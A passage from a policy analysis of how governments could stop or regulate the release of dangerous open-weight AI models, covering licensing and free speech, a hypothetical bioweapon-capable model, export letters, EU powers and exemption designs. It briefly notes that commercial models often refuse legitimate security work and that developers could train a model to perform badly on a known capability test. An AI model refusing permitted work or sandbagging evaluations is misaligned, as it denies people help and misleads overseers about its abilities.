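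These safeguards make sense whether or not weights are speech. They give developers a predictable procedure, though they take some government staff time, and a scheme without them would probably fail in court if weights are speech.

A licensing scheme with good procedures would still fail if it restricted too much. A licence requirement limited to models that had failed a test for biological weapons would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. A requirement for every large open model would be much harder to defend. Secret tests would also cause problems, because a developer cannot easily challenge results it is not allowed to see. The June executive order provides for a classified test of hacking ability.

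### A dangerous model 30 days before release

Suppose a company in Seattle has trained a model using 8 × 10^24 operations and plans to publish the weights in 30 days. It lets the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine the model. CAISI finds that, after cheap retraining, the model could guide someone with a biology degree through making a dangerous virus. The company disputes the result and still plans to publish the weights.

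The state laws do not apply because the model is far below their threshold of 10^26 operations, and even above it they contain no general ban on releases. Congress could pass an emergency law in 30 days, but it has not yet passed even a routine one on the subject. The White House can ask the company to wait, but the June order concerns hacking and gives officials no power to stop a release.

The Commerce Department could send a letter the next day under the section of the export rules that covers chemical and biological weapons. That section lets the department require a licence by notifying a single company, and it applies to exports anywhere in the world. It would be a better ground than the military-intelligence provision the department used against Anthropic. The company would probably sue, arguing that publication needs no licence and that the letter is a prior restraint on speech.

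Nobody can confidently predict how a judge would rule. The government would be in a weaker position than in most lawsuits because it would have to win at every stage. If a judge suspended the letter for even one afternoon, the company could publish, and a later ruling for the government could not undo the publication.

If CAISI shared its results, the European Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk and then ask the company to withhold it from the EU market. The process, including ten working days for the company to respond, might just fit into 30 days, but the Commission has never publicly done this for an open model. The company could object that the Act does not yet cover a model it has not placed on the market. It could also exclude EU users and publish the model elsewhere, but people in Europe would soon find a copy.

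The letter is therefore the only official measure with a realistic chance of stopping the release in time, but its legal basis is untested. A voluntary delay would be more reliable, and the company might agree to one if its lawyers were worried about liability. Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent settles whether releasing an open-weight model that later enables a large attack counts as negligence.

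If the weights are already public, officials can ask Hugging Face and other hosts to remove them. They can restrict the materials an attacker would need, an option NTIA considered in 2024, or ask companies that make DNA to check their orders more carefully. They can also warn hospitals and laboratories and prosecute anyone who tries to make the virus. These measures could still save many lives, since a model cannot produce a virus without laboratory work.

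The US government has even fewer options if the developer is Chinese and publishes without warning. An export letter would have no practical effect on that developer. Commerce could try to stop American companies from hosting or selling the model by using an executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay describes that order as aimed at imports. But the reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, objects that a US ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

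EU law looks stronger on paper because, according to the European Commission, its duties apply to developers in any country that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, even for free. But the Commission could collect a fine only from a company with money or business in Europe. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* recognised in 2024 that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not restrict publication too, so any lasting solution for foreign models would need an agreement with China.

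### Designs that would be easier to change

Legislators could make a new exemption easier to narrow later by including a capability trigger. This would end the exemption for any model that reached a fixed level of danger, regardless of training compute. Mishcon de Reya considers such a rule easier to justify in law than one based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm. However, companies would then dispute the tests instead of the exemption, and a weak test could become as hard to change as a weak threshold. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a known test, and a model that tested below the trigger could become dangerous months later if someone found a better way to use it.

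An expiry date would end the exemption after a set period, such as three years, unless legislators renewed it. Its defenders would then need a majority to keep it, much as opponents of an EU delegated act need a majority to stop one. Restrictions could also have expiry dates. In the invented example from the option-value argument, if an expiry date cut the chance of a restriction outlasting its purpose from 50% to 10%, the loss that justifies waiting would fall from 605 to 209.

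But legislators often renew expiring laws routinely, especially when an industry depends on them. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, for example, has only a weak deadline. It runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A stricter deadline would be a better check but would make it harder for startups to plan.

Under tiered release, a developer gives a model to a small group first, then to more users, and publishes the weights only if nothing has gone badly wrong. Commerce improvised a version of this in June for Mythos 5, a closed model. Mishcon de Reya favours tiered access with accountability over a choice between unrestricted models and closed ones, partly because commercial models often refuse legitimate security work. The delay would help against software flaws but hardly against biological weapons, where defences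 take much longer to develop. Publishing the weights would still be irreversible. The first tier would also tend to favour large companies over the small teams that most need open models.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, proposes that leading AI companies release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule in return for protection from antitrust law. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection from Congress so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models.

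This is the only one of the four designs that offers companies something in return for accepting tests. It would also give developers who now rely on Chinese models an American alternative. However, it would not affect Chinese companies, or American companies that don't need antitrust protection. The schedule could also create expectations that make an exemption hard to withdraw. Businesses would plan around the next release, so evaluators who failed a model would face pressure from its developer and from every company waiting for it.
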